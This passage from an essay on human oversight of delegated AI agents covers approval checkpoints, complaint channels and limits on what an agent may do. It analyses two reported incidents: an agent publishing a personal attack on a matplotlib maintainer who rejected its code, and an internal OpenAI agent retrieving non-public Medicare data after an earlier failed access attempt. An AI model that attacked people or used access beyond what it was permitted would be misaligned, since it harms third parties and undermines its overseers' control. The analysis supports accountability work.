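The Singapore guidance recommends checkpoints at which a human must approve what an agent is about to do, but deciding where to put them is harder. Valente suggests four considerations: whether the act can be undone, how much it affects the user's interests, whether it expresses something essential about who the user is, and whether there is time for a proper review. In a deposit dispute, the agent can send a polite reminder without approval, but the tenant must approve an accusation of fraud. A retraction never reaches everyone who heard the accusation, and nothing in such a dispute is too urgent to wait for the tenant's review.

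Valente's list measures consequences only by their effect on the user. The landlord's job would count only to the extent that losing it caused trouble for the tenant. A deployer that uses the list should add the interests of everyone the act affects.

Valente would forbid agents to do some things on their own, even with the user's consent. These include making binding contracts and making public statements in the user's name when much is at stake. Under that rule, Sebastian Heyneman's agent would have had to wake him before accepting the Davos sponsorship. But a ban on contracts seems too broad. A tenant might sensibly let her agent accept any offer to return the full deposit, and a limit on what the agent may give up would protect her well enough. The case for a ban is stronger when the agent speaks publicly about other people, because the user cannot consent to a risk on their behalf.

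Each approval takes time, and too many defeat the purpose. If the assistant asks about every trivial step, the tenant will soon approve everything without reading it. Valente also describes a worse failure, "agency laundering", in which the interface makes refusal so awkward that the user formally decides but the agent effectively does. The record of a single approval looks the same whether or not the user really decided, but the difference shows over many approvals. A user who is really deciding takes longer over serious messages and sometimes says no, rather than approving two hundred in a row within two seconds each. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the guidance calls for human oversight adapted to automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine produces.

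Approving an agent's work also takes skill. Mateescu worries that people who delegate a task for long enough lose the ability to judge how well an agent does it. Someone who hasn't written a difficult letter in ten years may read the agent's draft carefully and still miss what is wrong with it.

### A way for the person harmed to reach someone

The landlord has no account with the deployer and may not know it exists. Schiavi's public name would help him little without an address or any duty to reply. Each message should state that an AI assistant wrote it, on whose behalf, and where to complain. It should also carry a reference number so that the deployer can find the record.

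A complaints inbox for third parties is easy to set up but takes more work to run. Some complaints will be dishonest. For example, a landlord who wants to keep a tenant's deposit could complain about every reminder the AI sends. The deployer could pause messages to third parties as soon as it receives a complaint, and leave the tenant free to pursue her claim herself. The usual failure is that nobody reads the inbox. The deployer can detect this by measuring how long it takes for someone with the power to act to reply to a complaint, without counting automatic acknowledgements.

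### The tenant's instruction, rewritten

With these terms, "Please get it back for me" might become:

> Write to my landlord, at the address in the lease, and ask him to return my deposit. You may read the lease and our emails about the flat, and nothing else. Send two polite reminders, a week apart. Don't write to anyone else, and don't look for information about him. Say only what those documents show. If a message would make an accusation, threaten legal action or offer to accept less, show it to me with its source and wait. Don't spend any money. Stop when he pays or objects, when both reminders have gone unanswered, or after one month, and tell me where things stand.

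The deployer would use the software to enforce the limits on recipients, data and money. It would add the notice and complaints address to each message, keep the log, and name an employee who could switch the agent off.

The landlord would still have ignored both reminders. The agent would then have stopped and told the tenant, who could have gone to court or written an angrier letter herself. She would have recovered the deposit more slowly than she hoped, but no more slowly than in the original case. The instruction does not stop the model from inventing facts, but the tenant would have had to review any invented fact before it was used, and it would have had no source attached.

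Hardly anyone will type a paragraph like this. A form with sensible defaults could produce most of it from three or four answers. The deployer is much better placed to write that form than the tenant is to think of every limit.

### The attack on the matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small performance improvement (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to its attack, which accused him of prejudice.

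The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active and that no one had claimed responsibility. The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. Shambaugh thinks that probably nobody ordered the attack, but without a full log this remains unverified.

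The agent could not answer for the post. It published an apology within days but left the attack online, which shows that an agent can produce an apology without repairing anything. Its ability to act came largely from the operator, who gave it the task, the accounts and the blog. Attacking a reviewer fell outside the task of fixing bugs, although the blog was meant partly for publishing opinions.

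The operator had plenty of control. The operator told the agent to respond without asking, which overrode its usual practice of consulting its owner, at least for that conversation. The operator could not easily have foreseen this particular attack, but some kind of quarrel was foreseeable, because the agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and push back, and allowed nearly everything short of being obnoxious or leaking private information. After the post appeared, the operator could no longer claim ignorance, and the only correction they gave the agent was "you should act more professional".

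Most of the responsibility therefore belongs to the operator, who configured and used the agent. The companies behind the models can fairly be asked why their models would write a personal attack, but the operator switched among several providers, so none of them could see everything the agent did. Calling the project an experiment may have made it easier for the operator to watch the quarrel as a spectator. Still, observers' anger at an anonymous operator is not evidence that the operator ordered the post. Shambaugh would have to identify the operator before a defamation claim could make much progress.

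The victim did most of the explaining. Shambaugh reconstructed the events, asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, which hosts the code, to preserve the account as a public record. The operator should have done this work, under a name that at least GitHub had verified. Requiring approval for posts about named people would probably have prevented the attack. But Shambaugh had nobody to turn to for six days because no named person had a duty to respond.

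### The Medicare data breach

In the Australian case, we must first establish who gave the instruction. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal agent, without the safeguards usual in public models, whose task was to research medical spending. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation". The instruction therefore came from inside OpenAI and not from a customer, but this doesn't identify the person responsible for it. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of runs, and at that scale, quite possibly no employee had ever read this task.

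The argument from derived agency is strongest here because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so no one else could have supplied the goal or the permissions. Researching medical spending is harmless in itself, but the company chose to let an agent without the usual safeguards reach live government websites. It could have known that such an agent might go where it had no permission, even without foreseeing the breach of this portal. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, was responsible for a flaw in its portal, but that does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility for what its agent did there.

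The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) describes a "rogue" agent, which makes it easy to picture a culprit other than the company. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, resisted this by saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It is less clear whether OpenAI broke any existing law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave no direct answer when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no existing law. A government review has suggested a new offence for a company that develops a model which does harm, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Like negligence, the offence would depend on what the company could reasonably have done.

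The agent's terms of delegation did not limit it to published data or require it to stop and report when a site refused it access. Before it reached Medicare, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. With both terms in place, it would have stopped there, and the breach would not have happened.

The other omission concerned contact. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh knew at once that someone had harmed him but not who was responsible, whereas here OpenAI knew who was responsible but Services Australia did not know that anything had happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's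 office heard of it nine days after the email.

OpenAI eventually told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, apologised publicly on 28 September and set up a task force. Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI was the right party to answer, but it should have done so in August, by having a named person telephone someone at the agency and make sure they understood. The government now plans to penalise AI companies that do not report such incidents "rapidly". Agencies will have to give the companies a contact who is available whenever a report arrives.
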